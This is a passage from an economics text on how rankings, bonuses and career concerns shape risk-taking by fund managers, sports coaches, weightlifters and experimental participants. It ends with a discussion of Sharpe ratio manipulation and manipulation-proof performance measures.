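The amount of money a manager controls is only a rough guide to the manager's income, so Cen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers*, linked managers of US stock funds to Census Bureau pay and job records for 2000 to 2014. They looked for job changes that came with a large change in income.

Very good returns raised a manager's chance of changing jobs with a pay increase of at least 20%, while very poor returns barely affected the chance of a job change with a pay cut of at least 20%. These effects alone would encourage managers to gamble. But poor returns also lead investors to withdraw money, and large withdrawals raised the chance of a job change with such a pay cut by 4 percentage points.

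These results do not directly contradict those of Chevalier and Ellison, who studied an earlier period and counted managers as terminated after they lost assets, regardless of their pay. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2014) also concludes that past returns and fund flows largely determine managers' career outcomes.

Cen and colleagues found that pay rises with the assets a manager controls, but at a diminishing rate, which gives the manager a reason to avoid large swings in assets. Bonuses make up about 30% of the median manager's pay, and returns affect bonuses even apart from their effect on assets. Cen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dou, Kogan and Wu, which found that managers choose portfolios that protect them against withdrawals, even when this lowers performance. This finding is more direct evidence that caution can cost investors money than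 the age comparisons are.

### Fourth downs in American football

The harm from caution is easier to estimate in American football, where thousands of similar plays show roughly what each choice is worth. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth down it usually kicks, either for a field goal worth 3 points or to push the opponent back. It can also "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

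The economist David Romer analyzed this decision in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006). Suppose a team faces a fourth down two yards from the goal line early in a game. A field goal is almost certain to succeed. A touchdown, worth 7 points with the extra kick, has about a three-in-seven chance, so both choices average 3 points. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, a much worse position than it would have after a kickoff. If that difference is worth 2 points, going for it is better by 4/7 × 2, or about 1.1 points. Going for it remains the better choice as long as the chance of a touchdown is above 20%.

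Romer used first-quarter plays from the 1998 to 2000 National Football League seasons to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances of success from third-down plays. His analysis favored going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. It favored kicking on another 1,604, and teams went for it on only nine of those.

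Early in a close game, each extra point adds about the same amount to a team's chance of winning. A coach who wanted only to win would therefore be close to risk-neutral about points, so the wish to win cannot explain why coaches kick so often. Career concerns could explain it. In the example, going for it fails more often than it succeeds, and everyone can see that the coach gave up 3 nearly certain points, while the advantage in field position is harder to see. However, coaches who misjudged the odds would make the same choices, and Romer's data on plays cannot separate the two explanations.

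Coaches have since become much bolder, going for it on about one fourth down in five by the early 2020s, up from roughly one in eight in the mid-2010s. During those years, teams hired more analysts, and models that estimate the value of each choice became widely available. The Philadelphia Eagles also won the championship for the 2017 season while being unusually aggressive on fourth downs. Better offenses may explain part of the rise, since going for it is a better choice when it succeeds more often.

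The change is also consistent with herding. In 2000, coaches who failed on fourth down had usually made a choice that few colleagues would have made, whereas those who fail today can point to other teams that do the same and to a published estimate that supported the decision. As bold choices become more common, a failure is weaker evidence about a coach's ability, so the penalty for trying should fall.

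Whether rewarding results encourages gambling or caution depends on how the reward varies across the results the agent could plausibly reach from its current position. A young fund manager who is level with the market has more to lose from a bad year than to gain from a good one, so the manager does best to play safe. If the same manager falls far enough behind that dismissal is likely anyway, a gamble may be the best chance of keeping the job.

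## Athletes and teams that are behind

Theory predicts that a competitor who is behind will take more risk than one who is ahead. In many sports the score, the time left and the gamble are all public, so the data can show whether competitors do this and sometimes whether they take enough risk.

### Hockey's pulled goalkeeper

An ice hockey team normally plays with a goalkeeper and five skaters. A team losing late in the game can "pull" its goalkeeper and send on a sixth skater, which strengthens its attack but leaves its net empty. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the effect from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When a team sent on a sixth attacker, its chance rose to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

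Pulling the goalkeeper triples a team's own scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six. With an empty net, the team falls a further 0.14 goals behind per minute on average. But a loss by two goals counts the same in the standings as a loss by one. An NHL team gets two points for a win, one for a loss in overtime and none for a loss in regular time, so reaching overtime is worth about 1.5 points.

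These rates give the following results for a team one goal behind. The calculation stops at the next goal, so it leaves out comebacks from two goals down.

| Time left | Chance of drawing level, goalkeeper on | Chance of drawing level, goalkeeper off | Average change in goal difference, goalkeeper off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 3.8% | 10.1% | −0.12 |
| 2 minutes | 7.3% | 17.0% | −0.20 |
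| 4 minutes | 13.5% | 24.8% | −0.29 |
| 6 minutes | 18.8% | 28.4% | −0.34 |

With the goalkeeper on, the average change in goal difference is zero. Pulling the goalkeeper with two minutes left lowers that average by a fifth of a goal but more than doubles the chance of drawing level, so the team's expected points in the standings rise. Since the team wants points, this gamble does not harm it the way a fund manager's gamble can harm investors.

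### When to pull

A coach can also leave the goalkeeper on for now and pull him later. Asness and Brown therefore work backward from the last ten seconds of the game, comparing at each step the value of pulling now with the value of waiting. Ten seconds without a goalkeeper add 1.32 percentage points to the team's chance of scoring and 3.65 to its chance of conceding. Let $L$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the points the team can expect if, ten seconds from now, it is level, one goal behind or two goals behind. Pulling the goalkeeper is the better choice if

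$$0.0132\,(L - B_1) > 0.0365\,(B_1 - B_2).$$

Pulling the goalkeeper is therefore worthwhile only if scoring would help the team at least 2.8 times as much as conceding would hurt it. With a minute left, scoring helps a team that is one goal behind more than ten times as much as conceding hurts it, because the team will probably lose anyway. Earlier in the game, the team has a fair chance of scoring with its goalkeeper on, and conceding a second goal would hurt it more. In Asness and Brown's model, a team one goal behind should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. A team two goals behind should pull him with 13 minutes left, put him back if it scores, and pull him again with 6:10 left if it is still one behind.

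The exact times depend on the scoring rates, but an earlier draft that used empty-net rates about 40% too low for both teams still gave a time of 5:40. A bigger worry is that coaches choose when to pull the goalkeeper. Lambert (2026), in *Coaches Room*, a column by former NHL coaches, says they often do it when their team has sustained possession near the opponent's goal. Teams would probably score less often if they pulled the goalkeeper at an arbitrary moment. Asness and Brown find that if the sixth attacker were 25% less productive, the best time to pull would be with about four minutes left, and that the attacker's productivity would have to fall by 60% to justify waiting until the last minute.

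Other models give different times for pulling the goalie. Asness and Brown cite a simulation by Beaudoin and Swartz that recommends doing it with three minutes left for a visiting team when both sides are at full strength, partly because a team that waits may get a better chance when an opponent is sent off for a penalty. A model by Zaman, which tracks the position of the puck, gives 8:07 left when the puck is near the opponent's goal and 5:09 when it is near the team's own. All the studies Asness and Brown list recommend pulling the goalie earlier than coaches traditionally did.

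### What coaches do

Coaches have slowly moved toward pulling the goalkeeper earlier. The data analyst Meghan Hall found that teams one goal behind did so with an average of 73 seconds left in 2013–14, 106 in 2019–20 and 97 in 2020–21, according to *Analytics with Alison*, a column on the NHL's website. Hall's *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (Hockey Graphs, 2020) describes little change for teams two goals behind.

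According to The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, teams that pulled their goalie when one goal behind tied the game 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% in the 2021 season. At Asness and Brown's scoring rates, the average pull times in those seasons would produce ties about 12% and 15% of the time. Earlier pulling can therefore account for much of the improvement, though luck and better attacking play may have contributed.

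More recent figures suggest that teams are leaving their nets empty for longer. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that goals into an empty net rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season. Lambert, writing in January 2026, says that pulling the goalie with two and a half minutes left is statistically better than waiting for the final minute, and that a team two goals behind can justify doing so with four to four and a half minutes left. Both times are still much later than Asness and Brown recommend.

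Teams lose less by waiting until 1:40 than the gap between 1:40 and 6:10 suggests. By the same simple calculation as in the table, a team that is one goal behind with 6:10 left ties the score 19% of the time if it never pulls its goalkeeper, 25% if it pulls at 1:40, and 29% if it pulls at once. Coaches who wait until 1:40 therefore get about two thirds of the benefit of pulling at once. Asness and Brown estimate that the best strategy is worth about four points over an 82-game season compared with never pulling the goalkeeper, so the gain over current practice must be lower.

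As coach of the Minnesota Wild, Dean Evason pulled his goalkeeper with 9:20 left in one game and 8:19 left in another, when his team was far behind. Zone Coverage's *Why Does Dean Evason Pull the Goalie So Early in Games* calls this practically unheard of. The Wild scored after the change in both games but lost both. In Asness and Brown's model, a team three goals behind should pull its goalkeeper with 23:40 left, before the final period begins, although they admit that their assumptions are less reliable that early in a game.

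Asness and Brown attribute the delay mainly to coaches protecting their reputations, as they may also do on fourth down in American football. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper at 0–2 with ten minutes left and loses 0–5 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits and loses 1–2 can say that the team played hard and was unlucky. The stigma of pulling early has weakened as teams, reporters and fans have accepted the mathematics, according to The Ringer's *How Hockey's Golden Age of Goalie Goals Explains the State of Sports* (2025). Coaches may also have misjudged the odds.

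### Weightlifters and the weight they announce

Weightlifters choose how much risk to take by announcing before each attempt how many kilograms they will try to lift, whereas hockey coaches make an all-or-nothing choice. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

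A lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts toward the final score. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because it widens the gap between the results of success and failure. On average, lifters succeed in 73% of their first attempts at the snatch and 40% of their third. For the clean and jerk, the rates are 81% and 32%. Because failures are common, rankings change a good deal during a competition, and the same athlete is often ahead at one point and behind at another.

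Weaker weightlifters are behind more often. If they also choose different weights or fail more often, simply comparing lifters who are ahead with those who are behind will mix the effect of rank with the effect of ability. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compared each lifter's choices at different ranks within the same competition. They also accounted for how a lifter's rank depends on earlier attempts.

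Lifters took the least risk in first place and the most around sixth. A lifter in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same lifter would in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the announced weights fell, and by about seventeenth they were no different from those of leaders.

The changes in announced weight fit the way medals are awarded to the top three. The largest changes between neighboring ranks were from first to second (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth (0.24 kg). Lifters also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when those distances were reversed. The extra risk disappears far down the ranking, possibly because someone in twentieth place has almost no chance of a medal even with a very heavy lift.

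### Whether the extra weight paid off

Each additional kilogram reduced the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg in sixth place would reduce it by only about two points. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that, judged by kilograms alone, heavier announcements are gambles that anyone risk-averse should turn down. Whether that is right depends on what the lifter already has.

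Suppose a lifter's last clean and jerk attempt has a 57% chance of success at 150 kg and a 55.8% chance at 151 kg. If the lifter's earlier attempts all failed, another failure means a zero. The expected result is 85.5 kg for the lighter weight and 84.3 kg for the heavier one, so the extra kilogram lowers the average. But if the lifter has already lifted 147 kg, a failure leaves the total unchanged. The lighter attempt then adds an average of 1.7 kg to the total, and the heavier one adds 2.2 kg. The extra kilogram would raise the expected total even if it reduced the chance of success by as much as 14 percentage points.

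Many trailing lifters may therefore give up no expected kilograms when they take more risk. Leaders may instead give some up by choosing a lighter weight to protect their position. Genakos and Pagliero found that lifters respond to the prizes in the expected direction, but they did not estimate how the announcements affected final rank, so their results don't show whether lifters choose the best weight.

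At a given weight, the same lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this difference to psychological pressure; tiredness from earlier lifts did not explain it. Success rates were also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships.

The estimated effect of rank on success depends heavily on the controls for ability. When Genakos and Pagliero controlled for athlete, year and competition separately, a lifter in fifth place seemed 8 percentage points less likely to succeed than one in first, which would suggest that trailing athletes were worse at carrying out their gambles. But when they compared each lifter only with the same lifter at the same competition, fifth place made success 15 points more likely. Correcting for the influence of earlier attempts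 on rank reduced that to about 10 points.

### When a trailing team should take the safer shot

The riskier option can be better even for a team that is level. In basketball, a shot from close range is worth two points and one from long range is worth three. Asness and Brown compare a team that scores on half its possessions with two-point shots and a team that scores on 35% of them with three-point shots. The first team averages 1.00 points per possession and the second averages 1.05, so the riskier shot is better over a whole game.

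In the last seconds the choice depends on the exact deficit. Suppose a team has one shot left and would win half the time in overtime:

| Deficit | Chance of winning with a two-point shot (50% accurate) | With a three-point shot (35% accurate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 50% | 35% |
| 2 points | 25% | 35% |
| 3 points | 0% | 17.5% |

A team that is two points behind should take the three-point shot even if its accuracy drops to 30%. The shot would then be worth only 0.9 points on average, but it would win 30% of the time. A team that is one point behind should take the two-point shot, although the 35% three-point shot has a higher expected score.

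In baseball, if the score is tied when the home team bats in the last inning, a single run wins the game. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) points out that the team should then maximize its chance of scoring at least once, which may require different tactics from maximizing its expected runs. Suppose one approach produces one run half the time, another produces four runs a fifth of the time, and both otherwise produce none. The second averages 0.8 runs instead of 0.5, but the first is far more likely to break the tie. A team three runs behind would need the second approach, because a single run would still leave it losing.

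### Judging a gamble by the final score

Soccer teams are more likely to make a risky substitution when they are losing, according to a study by Grund and Gürtler that Genakos and Pagliero cite. That finding doesn't show whether the substitutions are a good idea. Losing teams are often weaker, and many would have lost whatever they did. More than four in five NHL teams that pull their goalkeeper when one goal behind fail to tie the game, but they would probably have done worse if they had kept the goalkeeper on the ice. A fair test has to compare teams of similar strength with the same score and time left.

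Even that comparison is complicated, because a team that is ahead may change its play too. Lambert says that players protecting a lead often sit back, stop skating and hesitate, while the trailing team plays with more urgency. By early January, teams had come back from at least two goals behind to win 71 of the 666 games played in the 2025–26 NHL season. Some of those comebacks may have happened more because the leading team became cautious than because the trailing team took risks.

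## Laboratory contests and rankings without prize money

Fund managers or hockey teams that are behind may be less able than those that are ahead, or may have different options. An experimenter can give everyone the same options, assign the prizes at random and work out in advance which choice is best. Some experimenters have also removed the prizes, to see whether people change how much risk they take merely because they can see their rank.

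### When a leader should copy a gamble

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two players choose simultaneously between a safe strategy and a risky one. They varied how strongly the outcomes of the players' risky strategies were correlated.

As in the earlier example, a leader who is one unit ahead and plays safe wins 69% of the time against a trailing player who takes a gamble with a standard deviation of 2. If the leader takes the same kind of gamble, the difference between their outcomes has a standard deviation of

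$$2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two gambles. With independent gambles, the leader's chance falls to 64%. With a correlation of 0.9 it rises to 87%, because the two players now tend to win and lose together. In this example, copying is better than playing safe whenever the correlation is above one half. A trailing player who expects to be copied should play safe, because only a different result can close the gap.

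Nieken and Sliwka report that participants mostly behaved as their model predicts. According to *Rank matters* (Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler, 2014), leaders were more likely to play safe when the outcomes were independent, but might imitate the trailing player's gamble when the outcomes were correlated. A fund manager could similarly protect a lead by buying the stocks that the closest rival holds. This might not reduce the fund's volatility, so studies that look for a fall in volatility could miss it.

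### Buying effort and buying spread

In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), 237 participants in Copenhagen competed in fixed groups of three. Each participant's result was their effort plus a random number drawn uniformly from −50 to 50. Participants could buy up to 30 units of effort and up to 30 units of spread. Each unit of spread extended the random number's range by one in both directions. The instructions compared effort to moving a cannon forward, and spread to lengthening its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely. Buying $x$ units of either cost $x^2/20$ Danish crowns.

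If the winner takes the whole prize of 360 crowns, risk-neutral players should in theory choose 30 units of effort and 10 of spread. At that point, another unit of effort would raise the chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth 3 crowns and costs 3. Another unit of spread would raise it by 1/360, which is worth 1 crown and costs 1.

Extra spread also makes last place more likely, by the same amount as first place. It therefore gains a player nothing if second prize is halfway between the other two, and loses money if only the last player goes without a prize. Every group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes:

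| Prizes in crowns, first to third | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Spread: predicted | Spread: observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Participants bought significantly more spread under the winner-take-all scheme than under any other, but the difference was at most 1.7 units, while theory predicts 10. The winner-take-all scheme also did not produce significantly more effort than the two schemes in the middle of the table.

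Participants probably bought some of the unprofitable spread by mistake. They bought about 1.9 units less in their fourth set of rounds than in their first. Those who did better on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers also bought less, except in the winner-take-all contest, where some spread was worth buying. But the mistakes cost little, since five units of spread cost 1.25 crowns, or about 20 US cents, and only one of the 25 paid rounds counted. Nobody could buy less than zero, so any careless choice also pushed the average up.

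People who bought more effort also tended to buy more spread, with a correlation of 0.29. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a desire to win explains both, and warn that an organizer who removes the gamblers may lose the hardest workers. Some participants may instead have chosen larger numbers for everything.

Andersson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nieken in which pairs of players chose their spread before their effort, much as in Hvide's model. Players who chose high spread worked less, as Hvide predicts. However, about half were still not choosing high spread after 27 rounds, and players seemed to ignore their opponent's spread when deciding how hard to work. Real players may therefore find it hard to reach the implicit agreement to limit effort that theory predicts.

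### Bets that make winning less likely

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a contest in which gambling never helps. In the basic version, four students each start a round with 100 tokens and can bet any number of them. A bet has a 20% chance of returning four times its size, and otherwise the student loses it. The student with the most tokens at the end of the round wins 100 Norwegian kroner, with ties settled at random, and the others get nothing.

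If three students each bet 50 tokens, a fourth who bets nothing wins whenever all three bets fail, which happens 51% of the time. A fourth who bets all 100 tokens wins only 20% of the time. Betting nothing is also best when everyone else bets nothing, because an equal share of the prize is worth as much as a 25% chance of winning it, which is better than the 20% chance from betting. The one-half rule for contests does not apply here because the gamble is lopsided and pays off too rarely.

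The experiment involved 192 students at the University of Stavanger, who played 15 rounds under one of four sets of conditions:

| Players | Winner's total announced | Return on a successful bet | Average bet | Bets of zero | Bets of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Yes | 10 times | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 times | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | No | 4 times | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
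| 2 | No | 4 times | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |

When a winning bet returns four times the stake, a bet of 100 tokens returns only 80 on average. The students who bet therefore lowered both their expected tokens and their chance of winning the prize. No attitude to risk can justify this, because the prize is the same size however a student wins it. At a tenfold return, betting raises expected tokens, but students bet about the same amount. This suggests they were trying to win the contest but were wrong about how to do it.

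Announcing the winner's total made the betting worse. In the example with three students who bet 50 and one who bets nothing, the cautious student wins 51% of rounds and each gambler only 16%, but in the other 49% of rounds the announced winner is a gambler with 250 tokens. A student who pays attention to winning totals will often see gambles that worked but never those that failed. Eriksen and Kvaløy found that students bet more after a round with a higher winning total. They were also more likely to bet nothing after a total of exactly 100, which indicated that a cautious player had won.

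Students in the same contest could learn opposite lessons. In the four-player contest with announcements and a fourfold return, the share of students betting nothing rose from 7% in the first round to 34% in the last. The share betting everything also rose, from 26% in the first five rounds to 34% in the last five.

Eriksen and Kvaløy conjecture that people follow a rule of thumb, learned from success stories, that winning requires risk. Their experiment doesn't test this against other explanations, such as the boredom of betting nothing 15 times. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, also studied a contest in which the best strategy is to take no risk. Their participants took less risk over time, apparently through trial and error rather than because they understood the contest, but they still took too much at the end.

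### Rankings that pay nothing

Dijk and colleagues tested whether people care about rank for its own sake. They ran 18 sessions with ten students each at the University of Gothenburg. Everyone started with 15,000 tokens and, in each of 12 periods, divided 100 shares among three types of lottery:

- **A long shot** gained 75 tokens per share one time in six and otherwise lost 15.
- **An even bet** gained or lost 20 tokens.
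- **A likely small gain** paid 15 tokens five times in six and otherwise lost 75.

All three had an average of zero, so the choice did not affect a student's expected tokens. In a third of the sessions, students earned money in proportion to their final tokens and saw only their own results. In another third, pay worked the same way, but students also saw a table of everyone's holdings. In the rest, pay depended on rank, from 500 Swedish kronor for first place to 100 for fifth and nothing below that.

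If a rival's total does not change, a student who is 5,000 tokens behind can catch up in a single period only with the long shot. A leader has reason to take less risk. If a student is 1,000 tokens ahead and the rival puts all 100 shares in the even bet, the student stays ahead 83% of the time by putting everything in the likely small gain, 75% with an independent even bet, and 58% with the long shot.

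The next table shows each lottery's share of the last-place student's portfolio minus its share of the first-place student's, in percentage points. The figures cover the first nine periods and are adjusted for sex, risk aversion and loss aversion.

| Treatment | Long shot | Likely small gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay by rank | +23.1 | −16.5 |
| Pay by tokens, ranking shown | +18.1 | −26.6 |
| Pay by tokens, no ranking | −6.0 | −4.9 |

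Neither figure in the bottom row is statistically significant, so losing tokens did not by itself make students choose long shots. They chose them when they could see that they were behind, even though their rank earned them nothing. Dijk and colleagues conclude that a desire for status is the main cause and that prize money adds little. The evidence on prize money is less clear, because the estimated effect of rank on long shots was 5.8 points smaller without prizes for rank, with a standard error of 9.8, so the true difference could be substantial.

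The long shot and the likely small gain have the same standard deviation, 36.7 tokens per share, so a researcher who measured only volatility would see no difference between a trailing student who chose the long shot and a leading student who chose the likely small gain. The same could happen with funds, where a leader might protect its rank by accepting a small chance of a very large loss.

Each lottery also came in a version with the same outcome for everyone and a version with a separate outcome for each student. Leaders should have preferred the shared version because it moves their rivals' results along with their own, but rank had no significant effect on this choice. Leaders may find it harder to work out how to copy nine opponents than to copy the single rival in Nieken and Sliwka's contest.

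### Finance professionals and students

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran a similar test with 252 finance professionals and 432 students. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) describe the task in detail in an earlier version with 204 professionals. Participants in groups of six began with 90 euros and invested for eight periods. A safe asset returned 1.5% per period, and a risky one returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Participants could borrow to invest up to 200% of their money in the risky asset. The students played for a third of these stakes.

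Professionals who saw only their own results put 87.8% of their wealth in the risky asset on average. Those who also saw an anonymous ranking, which had no effect on their pay, put in 104.1%. Those in a contest that paid nothing to the bottom three put in 110.8%.

The ranking mostly affected professionals who were behind. Those in first place invested about 95% whether or not they could see their rank, but those in the bottom three invested 116% to 120% when they could see it, around 30 percentage points more than professionals in the same positions who could not. After controlling for each person's own returns, investment rose by 5.7 points with each place further down the ranking, and by 7.8 points when there were prizes for rank.

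Students who were behind, by contrast, took more risk when rank determined their pay but not when they merely saw a ranking. The professionals also reported caring more about winning than the students did. Kirchler and colleagues leave open whether competitive people choose finance or working in finance makes people competitive. Their student result is hard to reconcile with that of Dijk and colleagues, whose students responded to a ranking without prizes. The tasks may explain the difference, since Dijk's students mainly chose the shape of their gambles while Kirchler's chose how much risk to take.

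The extra risk also raised the professionals' expected wealth. Increasing the risky share from 88% to 118% raises the expected return per period from about 3.3% to 4.0% and the standard deviation from 14% to 19%. The ranking led them to accept more risk, and whether that was harmful would depend on what their clients wanted.

In *Winners and losers in investment competition experimental study* (2024), participants also raised the risk of their portfolios when their rank was low. They did the same after dropping in rank, whatever their new rank.

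### What fund data leave mixed together

A fund manager who gambles after a poor first half of the year may want the bonus, may dislike being near the bottom of a published table, or may wrongly believe that a gamble is the best way up. Researchers cannot distinguish these reasons using records of returns. The experiments suggest that all three influence behavior, but they don't show how much each contributes in an actual fund company.

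The choice of remedy depends on why people take the risk. Jensen's proposal to make pay linear would remove the financial reason to gamble, but pay was already linear for the professionals who took more risk after seeing a ranking. Dijk and colleagues conclude that limits on bonuses may achieve little while managers can still compare their results, as do Kirchler and colleagues. For people who misunderstand the contest, publishing only the winners' results could make matters worse, as it did in Stavanger.

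The amounts at stake were small. Kirchler's professionals earned an average of 54 euros for 45 minutes, and each had only a one-in-five chance of receiving their investment winnings. Their average salary was 91,600 euros, and a bad result could not get them fired or drive away clients. Larger prizes might make people think harder about the odds or care more about money relative to pride. A typical session also lasted at most an hour or two, too short for a reputation to form.

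Rank in these investment games also depended heavily on luck, whereas people often treat a fund's rank as a sign of skill. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) found that the source of a ranking affects how much risk people take, so people may respond differently to a ranking based on lottery draws than to one that appears to measure ability.

The gambles were also simpler than real ones. Participants in *Grind or Gamble?* could only widen a symmetric range, and those in Stavanger had a single lottery. The students in Wuhan who built whole distributions had far more freedom but still could not lose more than their starting budget. A fund manager can combine stocks, borrowing and options to create a small chance of a very large loss, and these experiments provide little evidence of how often a leader would do so with other people's money.

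## Scores that extra risk cannot raise

To discourage gambling, an evaluator can change the score instead of the pay, aiming for a score that skill raises but extra risk alone does not. Economists have looked for such scores mainly in investment funds and forecasting contests. In both, someone who knows the usual scoring rule can improve their score without knowing anything more about the market or the event.

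### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

The best-known score that adjusts for risk is the *Sharpe ratio*, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It divides a fund's average return above the safe rate by the standard deviation of that excess return. A fund that beats the safe rate by 6 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. If the manager borrows to double every position, both numbers double and the ratio stays the same.

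A manager can still raise the Sharpe ratio by giving up gains, because the standard deviation counts an unusually good year as risk. A fund that beats the safe rate by 10 points in each of three years and by 50 points in a fourth has a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. If it gave up 30 points of the fourth year's gain, the ratio would be 2.89. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined analysts who always know which half of the firms in their industry will do better over the coming year. A fund that bought those firms' shares and bet against the rest would have earned about 64% a year from 1981 to 1999, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26.

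A manager can sell potential large gains to other investors instead of throwing them away. By selling a call option on a stock index, the manager receives cash now and gives up any gains above the strike price. Goetzmann and colleagues give an example in which the index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, while the safe rate is 5%. A manager who holds the index and sells call options on 84% of it, with a strike price close to the current price, raises the ratio to 0.731. The highest ratio that any combination of options could achieve is 0.748.

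The best combination also includes selling put options, which give the buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The seller in effect insures other investors against a crash, collecting regular payments but occasionally taking a very large loss. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998, had apparently sold such options on US stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

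Managers can also raise the ratio by changing their exposure partway through the period. Suppose a fund's excess returns have had a standard deviation of 15% so far, and the manager's best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. Goetzmann and colleagues' formula then gives the following levels of risk for the rest of the period:

| Average excess return so far | Best standard deviation from now on |
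| --- | --- |
| +14% | 13% |
| +6% | 19% |
| +2% | 51% |
| Below zero | As high as possible |

A manager judged by the Sharpe ratio has a reason to take more risk after a poor first half of the year, even without a bonus for rank. After bad luck, the manager needs large gains to raise the average return, whereas after good luck, a cautious manager can keep the high average and add little variation.

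Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, doubt that such tricks fool a careful evaluator for long. They find that if options sell at the prices given by the standard Black-Scholes formula, the gain in the Sharpe ratio is small, and it would take thousands of monthly returns to make the false outperformance statistically significant. They also find that switching exposure achieves little without superior information. An example from Goetzmann and colleagues partly supports these findings, since the greatest possible improvement is 19% when the evaluator uses annual returns but only about 1% with monthly returns. However, Guasoni and colleagues find that when options are expensive relative to the index's actual volatility, selling them can produce large and statistically significant gains, as it has in practice with S&P 500 options.

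### A measure that rewards only information

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, worked out what a score must look like if managers are not to game it. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists their four conditions:

1. The measure gives each fund a single number, so that an evaluator can rank funds.
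2. The number depends on percentage returns, not on the fund's size in money.
3. A manager with no special information cannot expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, but a manager with such information can.
4. The measure is consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices.

A measure meets these conditions if it rises with returns, is concave, gives each period its own separate term, and has the form of a power function. The result is

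$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{ft}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $\Delta t$ is the length of each in years, $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, and $r_{ft}$ is the safe return. The number $\rho$ (rho) sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. When $\rho$ is zero, the measure ignores risk, and evaluators usually choose a value between 2 and 4. The score $\hat\Theta$ is the constant, continuously compounded annual return above the safe rate that an investor with that dislike of risk would value as much as the fund's actual returns.

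At $\rho = 3$, each year's term is one divided by the square of the fund's growth relative to the safe rate. If the fund alternates between gaining 40% and losing 30% against that rate, the terms are 0.51 and 2.04, with an average of 1.276. The logarithm of 1.276 is 0.243, and dividing by −2 gives a score of −12.2%. The table compares this record with three others, at three values of $\rho$:

| Annual returns relative to the safe rate | $\rho = 2$ | $\rho = 3$ | $\rho = 4$ |
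| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always equal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| +30%, −30%, repeating | −9.4% | −13.7% | −17.4% |
| +40%, −30%, repeating | −6.9% | −12.2% | −16.5% |
| +20%, −12%, repeating | +1.5% | +0.4% | −0.8% |

The third record beats the safe rate by 5% a year on average and has a positive Sharpe ratio of 0.14, but it still scores far below the safe rate on the manipulation-proof measure. At $\rho = 3$, no gain in the good years could make up for losing 30% every other year.

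The measure also removes the reason to change exposure after good or bad luck. Each period adds its own term to the average, so past returns don't affect which choice is best for the next period.

To meet the third condition, the evaluator has to set $\rho$ to the benchmark's expected return above the safe rate divided by its variance (both in logarithmic terms). A benchmark that earns 6% above the safe rate with a volatility of 15% gives a $\rho$ of 0.06/0.0225, or about 2.7. Over a long record, an unskilled manager who holds the benchmark can then expect a score of about 3%. One who borrows to double that exposure can expect a score of zero, although the Sharpe ratio would barely change. One who keeps half the money in cash and the rest in the benchmark can expect 2.25%. More risk can therefore raise an unskilled manager's score if the fund takes less risk than the benchmark, but only up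 to the benchmark's score.

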